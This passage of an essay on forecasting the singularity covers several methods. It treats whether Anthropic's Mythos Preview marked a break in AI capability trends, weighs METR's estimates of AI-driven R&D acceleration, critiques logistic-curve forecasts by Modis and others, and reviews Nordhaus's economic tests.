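The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. In that case Mythos Preview is the only model after the break, so its score alone determines the later slope.

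Anthropic acknowledged that the score was uncertain. Few benchmarks are difficult enough to measure a model at this level, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. Anthropic also said it didn't know whether later models would continue the new trend.

### How one model can imitate a break

A forecaster has to wait for a change in the growth rate to show in the scores. If the best score has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30, the best model is 3.75 points above the old trend after three months and 7.5 points above it after six.

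Suppose also that scores have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 2 points. This is reasonable because Epoch AI's 90% range for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, is 142.6 to 147.3, which implies an error of about 1.4 points, and models also scatter around any trend. If the trend had not changed, a model would still score at least 3.75 points above it about 3% of the time. Someone who checks eight models and reports the one furthest above the trend has a 22% chance of finding such a score. An excess of 7.5 points would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand models, so after six months the forecaster can be fairly sure that something has changed.

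But a real change might be a single jump, as when a company trains one unusually large model and then goes back to its old rate of progress. The next table compares a jump of 6 points with a lasting increase from 15 to 30 points a year.

| Months since the change | Points above the old trend if the rate doubles | Points above the old trend after one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
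| 9 | 11.25 | 6 |
| 12 | 15 | 6 |

At six months, the doubling and the jump differ by 1.5 points, which is less than the error in one score. At twelve months, they differ by 9 points. So it takes about six months to notice a doubling and about a year to distinguish it from a jump of this size.

The slope ratio can't distinguish a jump that has only just happened from a change in the growth rate. Suppose the trend stays at 15 points a year, but the latest model is 6 points above it. If the forecaster draws a line from the breakpoint to that model, the ratio depends on how recent the breakpoint is.

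| Breakpoint | Gain on the old trend | Measured gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before the model | 7.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 months before | 5 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 2 months before | 2.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 |

These ratios cover much of Anthropic's range, and they come from one outlying model on an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic's ratio was also higher with the more recent of the two breakpoints, as expected if one model causes most of the effect. This doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was an outlier, because a real break would look the same at that stage.

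At the time, Todd thought the most plausible explanations were that the score was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind its rivals, or that it had used an unusually large amount of computing power. The last would fit with Mythos Preview costing about five times as much as its predecessor. He thought it less likely that AI had learned general skills that make long tasks much easier, or that it had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He also reported that outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale had placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend.

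### What the next models added

On April 16, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. It conceded that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic extended a line through its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

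Some readers concluded from Opus 4.7 that the trend had not changed. The objection is that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier, so it does not affect the slope ratio. It also appeared too soon to benefit much from any help Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's researchers. And if Mythos Preview is a larger and more expensive kind of model, a cheaper model can be on the old trend line while the frontier moves ahead.

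These are good reasons not to treat Opus 4.7 as a refutation, but the frontier rule can also exclude evidence that growth has slowed. After a jump of 5.8 points, a trend of 13.6 points a year takes about five months to catch up. If progress had returned to the old trend, every new model before September would have scored below Mythos Preview, and the rule would have excluded all of them, leaving the slope ratio high. A forecaster who uses the ratio should therefore also report how long it has been since a model last advanced the frontier.

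Anthropic's later system cards added few points to the frontier. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was no advance on Mythos Preview. In June, it described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. In July, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) again reported no overall advance.

Whether the change was a jump or a break therefore came to depend on models that the public couldn't see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for one step at Mythos Preview and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to about 1.9 when METR included Anthropic's internal models.

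METR studied Anthropic's records for eleven weeks and published its results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. This is much stronger evidence for a break than the slope ratio in April was, because it covers a whole year. On a trend of 15 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high adds an extra 13.5 points after twelve months, more than twice the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the trend.

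The estimate still depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch AI's public index, which covers the whole industry, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so Anthropic may have sped up while the industry's frontier did not.

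### A threshold for doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for a bend of this kind, described as dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

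This is a far better forecasting target than "the singularity" because it specifies a quantity, a factor of two and a cause. It also captures part of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. But a judge would have trouble applying several of its terms.

The threshold depends on which period sets the "fastest sustained rate". If a forecaster used the ECI's rate of 8 points a year from before April 2024, progress would have to reach 16 points a year. With the later rate of 15, it would have to reach 30. METR chose March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which is the more demanding choice and fits the word "fastest".

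The words "or expect" cause a bigger problem, because they allow the threshold to be met before anyone has measured a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how this happened. On November 9, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

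As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress. Someone who predicted that Anthropic would declare the threshold met before 2027 was right, but the filing isn't enough to confirm a prediction that Anthropic would observe a doubling due to AI in the same period.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A slope contains no information about its cause. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress:

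- It had interviewed the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview, and they had received little help from AI.
- The slope reflected work by earlier models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.
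- Several early claims that the model had made a major discovery turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic said it could not publish the details. The argument about earlier models is weaker. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that if less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, people should expect an even larger one from Mythos Preview.

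Greenblatt also disputed the calculation. He assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If AI makes researchers work L times as fast and they have no extra computing power for experiments, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. With L equal to 4, the result is about 1.75, close to Anthropic's threshold. A doubling requires L to be about 5.3, whereas Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it saw, or about 40. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the result varies widely across that range.

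| Exponent | Overall progress if researchers work 4 times as fast | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | About 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | About 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | About 3.7 times |

A judge who could measure researchers' productivity perfectly would still need to know this exponent to say whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In practice, the measurements are also poor. In April, Greenblatt guessed that AI let Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, not four times. Todd mentions a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

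Later estimates are higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about twelve times what it would be without AI. Cotra reached a similar figure by working backwards from a doubling of progress. She estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast if labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms. She raises this to perhaps ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the agreement between the two figures isn't independent proof that it did.

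Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a count of merged code instead of a survey. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is as useful as before, coding tools alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Assuming equal usefulness is a big assumption, because AI can easily produce long-winded code. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

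In its November assessment, METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thinks factors besides AI contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's explanation in April, since human discoveries could have started the acceleration and AI could have kept it going.

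If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which on a strict reading falls short of the doubling threshold. But Anthropic's policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI, and Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already met both conditions.

### Who does the measuring

Anthropic has the best data on its own progress, but it also decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. The answer affects which precautions its policy requires and how investors see the company, so it has reasons to prefer some answers to others. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure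 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

An estimate of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement was not false. But no measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a yes-or-no answer did not show how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

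The obvious solution is an outside evaluator such as METR, which accepted no payment from Anthropic, interviewed researchers and examined scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

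McCandlish has a point, because publicly explaining how to accelerate AI research could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But withholding the explanation leaves outsiders to trust METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, which would put it well below or well above the threshold.

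### A question about a lasting break

A scorable question should use public data, even though this means waiting for companies to release their models. Epoch AI's index is suitable because Epoch AI publishes the scores and doesn't make the models. At its recent rate, the frontier would gain 14 points in 2027, and at twice that rate it would gain 28. The halfway point is 21, so the question could be:

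*Will the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by at least 21 points during 2027? The rise is the highest score of any model released before January 1, 2028, minus the highest score of any model released before January 1, 2027. Both scores come from Epoch AI's public table as it stands on March 1, 2028. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, the question is void.*

Both scores must come from the same table because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new data. If each score has an error of 2 points, their difference has an error of about 2.8, and under either growth rate that difference would fall on the wrong side of 21 less than 1% of the time. The real risk of a wrong answer is higher because companies release models at irregular intervals, and one important release could come just after the deadline. A threshold of 28 would be worse because the answer would be no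 about half the time even if the rate had doubled.

A single jump of 7 points on top of normal growth would also make the answer yes, so the forecaster should ask the same question about 2028 and accept a lasting break only if both answers are yes. The cause of the break needs a separate question, decided by an outside judge. There should be an agreement before the work begins on which figures the judge will publish. Without it, people would judge a forecast that AI will double the pace of its own development mostly by whom they trust.

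A trend break is a bend that people can forecast and date to within several months, so their forecasts can be scored. It may still disappoint someone who expects the singularity to be obvious. By Epoch AI's measure, the pace of AI progress nearly doubled in early 2024, yet Todd recalls people saying at the time that the main method of training AI had hit a wall.

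## Forecasting the point where growth starts to slow

People who call the singularity an inflexion point mean the moment when progress is fastest, after which technology still advances but by less each year. Sandberg credits this meaning to the physicist Theodore Modis and to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists that formed around a magazine in 1988.

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, gives the Extropian version. It relies on the same feedback between population and technology as the doomsday formula, but has progress slowing near limits such as the speed of light. Progress must therefore peak in speed exactly once in history. The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the near edge of the singularity. It supports that guess by calculating when computers will match human brains, after which it predicts a rapid jump upward. The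 2035 date therefore estimates when the jump will start, not when progress will begin to slow.

Limits to growth don't guarantee an inflexion point either. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so exponential growth in anything that uses up resources must end. Cubic growth takes longer and longer to double, but the amount added each year never stops rising. A logistic inflexion point requires a ceiling, and Sandberg finds it less obvious that knowledge has one.

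Correctly forecasting the date of the inflexion point wouldn't tell us how dramatic it would be. In a mailing-list post, Sandberg (1997, *Re: Singularity: Generation gap*) pointed out that the curve could be gently sloped or nearly vertical there.

### Modis's argument

Modis argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. Growth along an S-curve is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow, as when a rumour spreads from people who have heard it to people who haven't.

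In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis asks when a logistic curve separates from the exponential it started out following. When the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks most readers would find too large to overlook, so he takes this as the latest possible position for Kurzweil's knee. He puts the earliest position at 10%, because he reasons that a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its growth can't yet affect society much. He compares such a process to a seedling small enough for a rabbit to eat. Modis concludes that any trend now approaching a knee can grow by a further factor of only seven to ten, and he can't think of a trend for which that would be alarming.

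The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on knowing that the trend is near 10% of its ceiling, which nobody can know without knowing the ceiling. Kurzweil's statement that computing is at the knee of its curve doesn't help, because the knee's position depends on how someone draws the graph.

Modis tried to locate the knee from examples, but his estimates changed over time. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) placed the knee anywhere between 3% and 28% of the ceiling, which left room for growth of up to a hundredfold. Much of the change came from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Modis allowed for five more doublings (a factor of 32) in 2006 and three (a factor of eight) in 2012.

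### How his slowdowns turned out

Modis also claimed in 2012 that several trends were already levelling off. The table compares his claims with rounded figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the International Telecommunication Union and the companies concerned.

| Trend | Modis's claim in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US output | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | Growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the previous twelve years |
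| Transistors per processor | Less than an eightfold increase remains | A thirtyfold increase by 2023 |
| Internet users | Ceilings of 72% of people in the US, about 67% in the EU and, for some years, 33% elsewhere | Over 90% in the US and EU and about 70% elsewhere by 2025 |
| Windows | Versions last for shorter and shorter periods after Windows XP | Windows 10 went longer than XP before a successor appeared |

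None of these slowdowns arrived as he described. The forecast for US output can be tested further, because a logistic curve is symmetrical. If the midpoint came in about 2012, the economy should have gained as much in the next twelve years as in the previous twelve. At 2017 prices, it gained about $3.3 trillion in the first period and $5.9 trillion in the second. The financial crisis of 2008 held down the earlier figure, but the later one gives no sign that growth had peaked.

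Modis was right about the slowdown but wrong about how close the ceilings were. US output is growing more slowly than its average of about 3.5% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so he had good reason to reject Kurzweil's single exponential for output. Growth in transistor counts also slowed a little. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, which is one doubling every two and a quarter years instead of every two.

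In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objected to the choice of trends. He said output is not an information technology and that the number of people doing anything will obviously level off. He prefers to measure the computing power that a constant dollar buys, which was still growing steadily on his 2024 plot.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached:

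growth rate = r × (1 − X/M)

Here X is the current level, M is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. When X is 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 5% lower than r. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the same X is 0.5% of it and the growth rate is 0.5% lower than r. With r at 40% a year, the forecaster has to distinguish a growth rate of 38% from one of 39.8% to tell which ceiling is right.

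The next table follows both curves from the same starting level, along with a pure exponential. Growth compounds continuously.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 21.9 | 24.5 |

The lower curve reaches its inflexion point after 7.4 years and the higher one after 13.2. After two years the curves differ by only 5%, so if each measurement could be wrong by 10% or 20%, the forecaster might need four years or more to tell them apart. By then the lower curve would be less than four years from its inflexion point.

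Modis's own example of US oil shows the same delay. An exponential fitted total production to date as well as a logistic curve did until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of its eventual ceiling. This is later than his 13% because a forecaster has to fit the exponential to the data, which makes the gap between them harder to see.

World population shows how wrong an early estimate of a ceiling can be. Modis's fit to twentieth-century data gives a ceiling of about 9 billion people. His fit to the last two thousand years gives 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700, with a possible error of 75% either way. Even the low end of that range, about 440 billion, is nearly 50 times the first estimate.

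The method works better once a curve has risen further toward its ceiling. Using data up to 1988, Modis forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths, and by 1995 it had. In 1988 the disease was already causing nearly 1% of deaths, so the curve was more than a third of the way to its ceiling.

### A slowdown that someone dated too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton School applied the method to AI. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models and found that the inflexion point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. METR's own logistic fit had put it far in the future.

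The best models around that date had time horizons of under two hours. An inflexion point lies halfway to the ceiling, so the curve implied that no model would get past about four hours. Three months after the paper appeared, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

The fitting method helps to explain the miss. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% then counts as 16², or 256, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 100% counts as only 16. A handful of recent models therefore determined the shape of the curve, and the six earlier years of growth hardly affected it. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

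Ge and colleagues offered the date to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not as a firm forecast. They wrote that data alone can't rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their paper does show that the same record can support very different dates. Its second model treats reasoning as a separate technology and puts the inflexion point on June 6, 2026, a year after the first date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, which is too early to test the second date.

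### Alexander's argument and the default of ignorance

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the Wharton curve as his chief example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but points out that we can't infer from this when it will happen. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off just after the latest data, and the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted the same for solar installations, but both trends continued.

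Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often people who predict a slowdown are wrong. That doesn't weaken his argument, which is that a forecaster must have a reason for expecting the bend at one time rather than another, and that the best reason is a model of the process behind the trend. Epidemiologists can forecast the peak of an epidemic because they know how fast the disease spreads, how fast people recover and how many can still catch it. For AI, he would expect a sceptic to have worked out at least the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress.

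For a process that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, under which we should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted A years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(A + s). He dates the AI trend from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

The law's forecast depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024.

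| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, when Alexander dates the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

A trend could also end by accelerating again, so the chance of a slowdown is less than the 50% chance that the trend ends. Lindy's law is a reasonable argument against expecting the bend this year, but it can't be used to predict when the bend will come.

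### What known limits can add

A forecaster who knows of a physical constraint can better predict when growth will slow. Suppose the electricity used by the largest AI training runs doubles every year, and no company could obtain more than sixteen times today's amount. The doubling must then stop within four years. If the limit is twice as high, it must stop within five. When growth is this fast, a twofold error in the limit shifts the date by only a year, so even rough estimates of chip production, power supply and training data are useful.

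Even a very distant limit can be used to estimate when growth will slow. Kurzweil replied to Modis in 2012 that physics still allowed a trillions-fold improvement in the price of computing. A trillion is about forty doublings, which would take 53 years at sixteen months each. By Kurzweil's own figures, then, this trend should slow by the late 2060s or a little after, which is consistent with his view that the ceiling comes after the singularity.

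These calculations give the latest date by which growth in one input must slow. It might slow sooner if investors lose interest. AI might keep improving after the input levels off, if researchers find ways to use less of it. Alexander notes that researchers have repeatedly overcome expected shortages of training data by inventing new ways to produce it. Power and chips set firmer limits, since power stations and factories take years to build and outsiders can count them.

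### One S-curve after another

A technology can reach its ceiling without ending the larger trend. According to a later addition to Krieger and colleagues' work, processor clock speeds stopped rising at about 5 GHz, and manufacturers began using several processors at once. A forecaster who correctly predicted the ceiling for clock speed would still have been wrong to conclude that computers had stopped improving.

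Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits. Each followed its own S-curve while the price of computing kept falling exponentially, and Kurzweil expects this pattern to continue. Modis answers that such a series is itself part of a larger S-curve, with slow periods between the steps. The airspeed record supports him. It rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because, in Alexander's account, nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

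In Modis's model, the steps in a series are short near the beginning as well as near the end, which weakens his claim that the end can be foreseen because each step becomes shorter. A product generation that lasts 41% as long as the longest one could mean that the technology is at 20% of its ceiling or at 80%. Modis put Windows in the second half of its growth because he took XP to be the longest-lived version, but Windows 10 later outlasted it.

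Ge and colleagues offer a different warning sign. In their model, technologies multiply one another's effects, so three that each improve by 20% a year produce total growth of 73% a year. When one levels off, growth falls to 44%, then to 20% after the second, and to zero after the third. On a log plot, the line becomes less steep at each stage, and it stays straight only if new technologies replace the old ones. Ge and colleagues conclude that the future of AI depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be predicted from a curve.

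### A question about a lasting slowdown

The forecasting question should use a measure that covers successive technologies and a period longer than an ordinary pause, so that forecasters don't mistake a pause for a ceiling. It should also be limited to whether growth slows, because a ceiling means that growth never resumes. Modis expected the lull in microchips to last about twenty years, and a question that closes soon enough to be useful could not distinguish a lull that long from a permanent end.

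The measure must not bend by itself, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily could appear to slow down as it passed the half-hour mark. The ECI avoids this particular problem because Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the performance of AI models, not from human working time. The question could be:

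*Will the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index rise less than half as much from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030 as it rose from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026? The frontier on each date is the highest score among models that developers had released by then. All scores come from Epoch AI's public table as it stands on March 1, 2031. The question is void if Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, or if fewer than five of its benchmarks leave the best model below 90%.*

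Half is a natural threshold because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate has fallen to half its starting value at the inflexion point. If growth stopped for one year and then resumed at the old rate, the index would still make two-thirds of its normal three-year rise, and the answer would be no. If it stopped for more than eighteen months, the rise would be less than half the normal amount, and the answer would be yes. The rule about benchmarks prevents a false slowdown when models answer nearly every question correctly and the index can no longer register improvement.

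"The singularity will happen in year X" can be scored as a forecast if it means that growth in a named quantity will start to slow that year. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting the year from the curve alone. They should give a narrow range of dates only when they can name the constraint that will cause the slowdown and estimate how much further the quantity can grow before reaching it.

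## Setting an economic threshold for acceleration

An AI index can rise quickly while most people's lives hardly change. A forecaster who takes "singularity" to mean accelerating progress may therefore prefer to measure the whole economy, and say the singularity has happened when output grows faster than some chosen rate.

### What output measures and what it misses

Economic output has a much longer record than any measure of AI. National statistical offices publish it on a fixed schedule, and no AI company decides what goes into it. It also weights each kind of progress by what people pay for it. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, considers this weighting essential. In a January 2017 draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he calculated that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. But an economy also needs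 labour, energy and raw materials, so cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster.

Official figures miss some of what people gain from technology. Nordhaus gives the example of the iPhone 6 camera, which added about $20 to the phone's cost and replaced a separate camera that might have cost $100 to $200. He estimated that the extra photographs people took were worth roughly $25 billion in 2015, none of which appeared in the statistics. A free service can even lower measured output. If a family replaces a paid tutor with a free AI system, its spending falls, although the child may learn just as much.

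Errors of this kind are probably too small to have hidden a singularity so far. Businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology, and if they get more from it than the statistics show, the gain appears in their own output. Consumers' purchases of it come to about 2.5% of the economy. If statisticians underestimated the improvement in those goods by 10 percentage points a year, they would underestimate total growth by about 0.25 points. Nordhaus's draft gives 0.025, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point, but even the larger figure is far below the growth rates associated with a singularity.

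Revisions to the data can also change the answer to a forecasting question. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau later raised this to 5.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. If the question had been whether productivity growth would exceed 5%, the answer would have been no in January and yes after the revision. A single quarter is a poor guide in any case, since the rate was only 1.6% in the next quarter, according to Quartz (2026).

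Output also responds late to new technology. Businesses took decades to learn how to use steam and electricity, so growth could speed up long after the invention that caused it.

### How growth could rise without faster innovation

Nordhaus built a model in which two inputs, labour and information capital, produce everything. Information capital means computers, software and similar equipment. Growth in output is

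g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × n

Here g(K) is the growth rate of the amount of information capital, g(A) is the rate at which its quality improves, n is the growth rate of the labour force, and α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α equals capital owners' share of national income.

Suppose that the labour force is constant, the quality of capital improves by 10% a year and the amount of capital grows by 5% a year. If α is 0.3, output grows by 4.5% a year. If α is 0.8, it grows by 12%. A rise in α can therefore speed up growth even if the pace of innovation does not increase.

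Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to an input when it becomes cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 10% relative to wages and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing per worker, and the share of their spending that goes to computing rises. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and that share falls.

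If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 as computing gets cheaper, and the economy eventually consists of information capital producing more information capital. If it is below 1, α falls towards zero and growth slows to the growth rate of the labour force, however good computers become. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on his graph. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year. Workers' share of output shrank towards zero, but output grew so fast that they still became rich.

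In the last stage of Nordhaus's model, output grows doubly exponentially, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but output is still finite on every date, so he had to choose a threshold, which he set at growth of 20% a year.

Growth could also rise if consumers shifted their spending towards the goods that improve fastest, but only up to the growth rate of the fastest industry. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 onwards and found a slight shift in the opposite direction, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year.

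### The six tests

The journal version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), appeared six years after the first draft. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists its six tests. The table shows them beside the US figures from the 2017 draft.

| Quantity | Prediction if a singularity is coming | US data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | 0.7 to 1.1 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Unclear | None |
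| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Against | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | For | About 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Against | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, especially software and research | For | Over a century away |
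| Productivity growth missing from official figures | Rising | No general speed-up in industries that use computers | Against | None |

The first test matters most, because an elasticity below 1 rules out a singularity in this model, but it is also the test Nordhaus could say least about. He estimates the elasticity for 1948 to 2014 at 1.08 if he assumes that technology improves capital and labour equally, and at 0.66 if he allows it to favour one of them. Earlier estimates also fall on both sides of 1, from about 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for a large group of countries.

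The sixth test looks for indirect signs of growth that the official statistics have missed. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than those statistics show, airlines and other businesses that use them would appear to become more productive for no recorded reason. From 1987 to 2014, the only industry with outstanding productivity growth was computer and electronics manufacturing, at 8% a year.

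To get a date from the third test, Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share of American income in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time that capital's share passes 80%. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, or up to twenty years earlier or later depending on which years he used to fit the line. This is an odd way to date an acceleration, because in his model the share climbs faster as capital accumulates faster. A straight line therefore gives the date on which growth would take off if nothing sped up beforehand.

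The fourth test is whether capital rises relative to output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped it because the ratio should fall as an economy automates and each machine produces more and more. Nordhaus's equations support this, because in the last stage of his model output per unit of capital grows as fast as capital improves. His prediction that the ratio will rise holds only if statisticians count a computer as two when it is twice as good, and do so accurately for decades. The ratio's slow fall since 1960 is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

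### Whether the economy would give any warning

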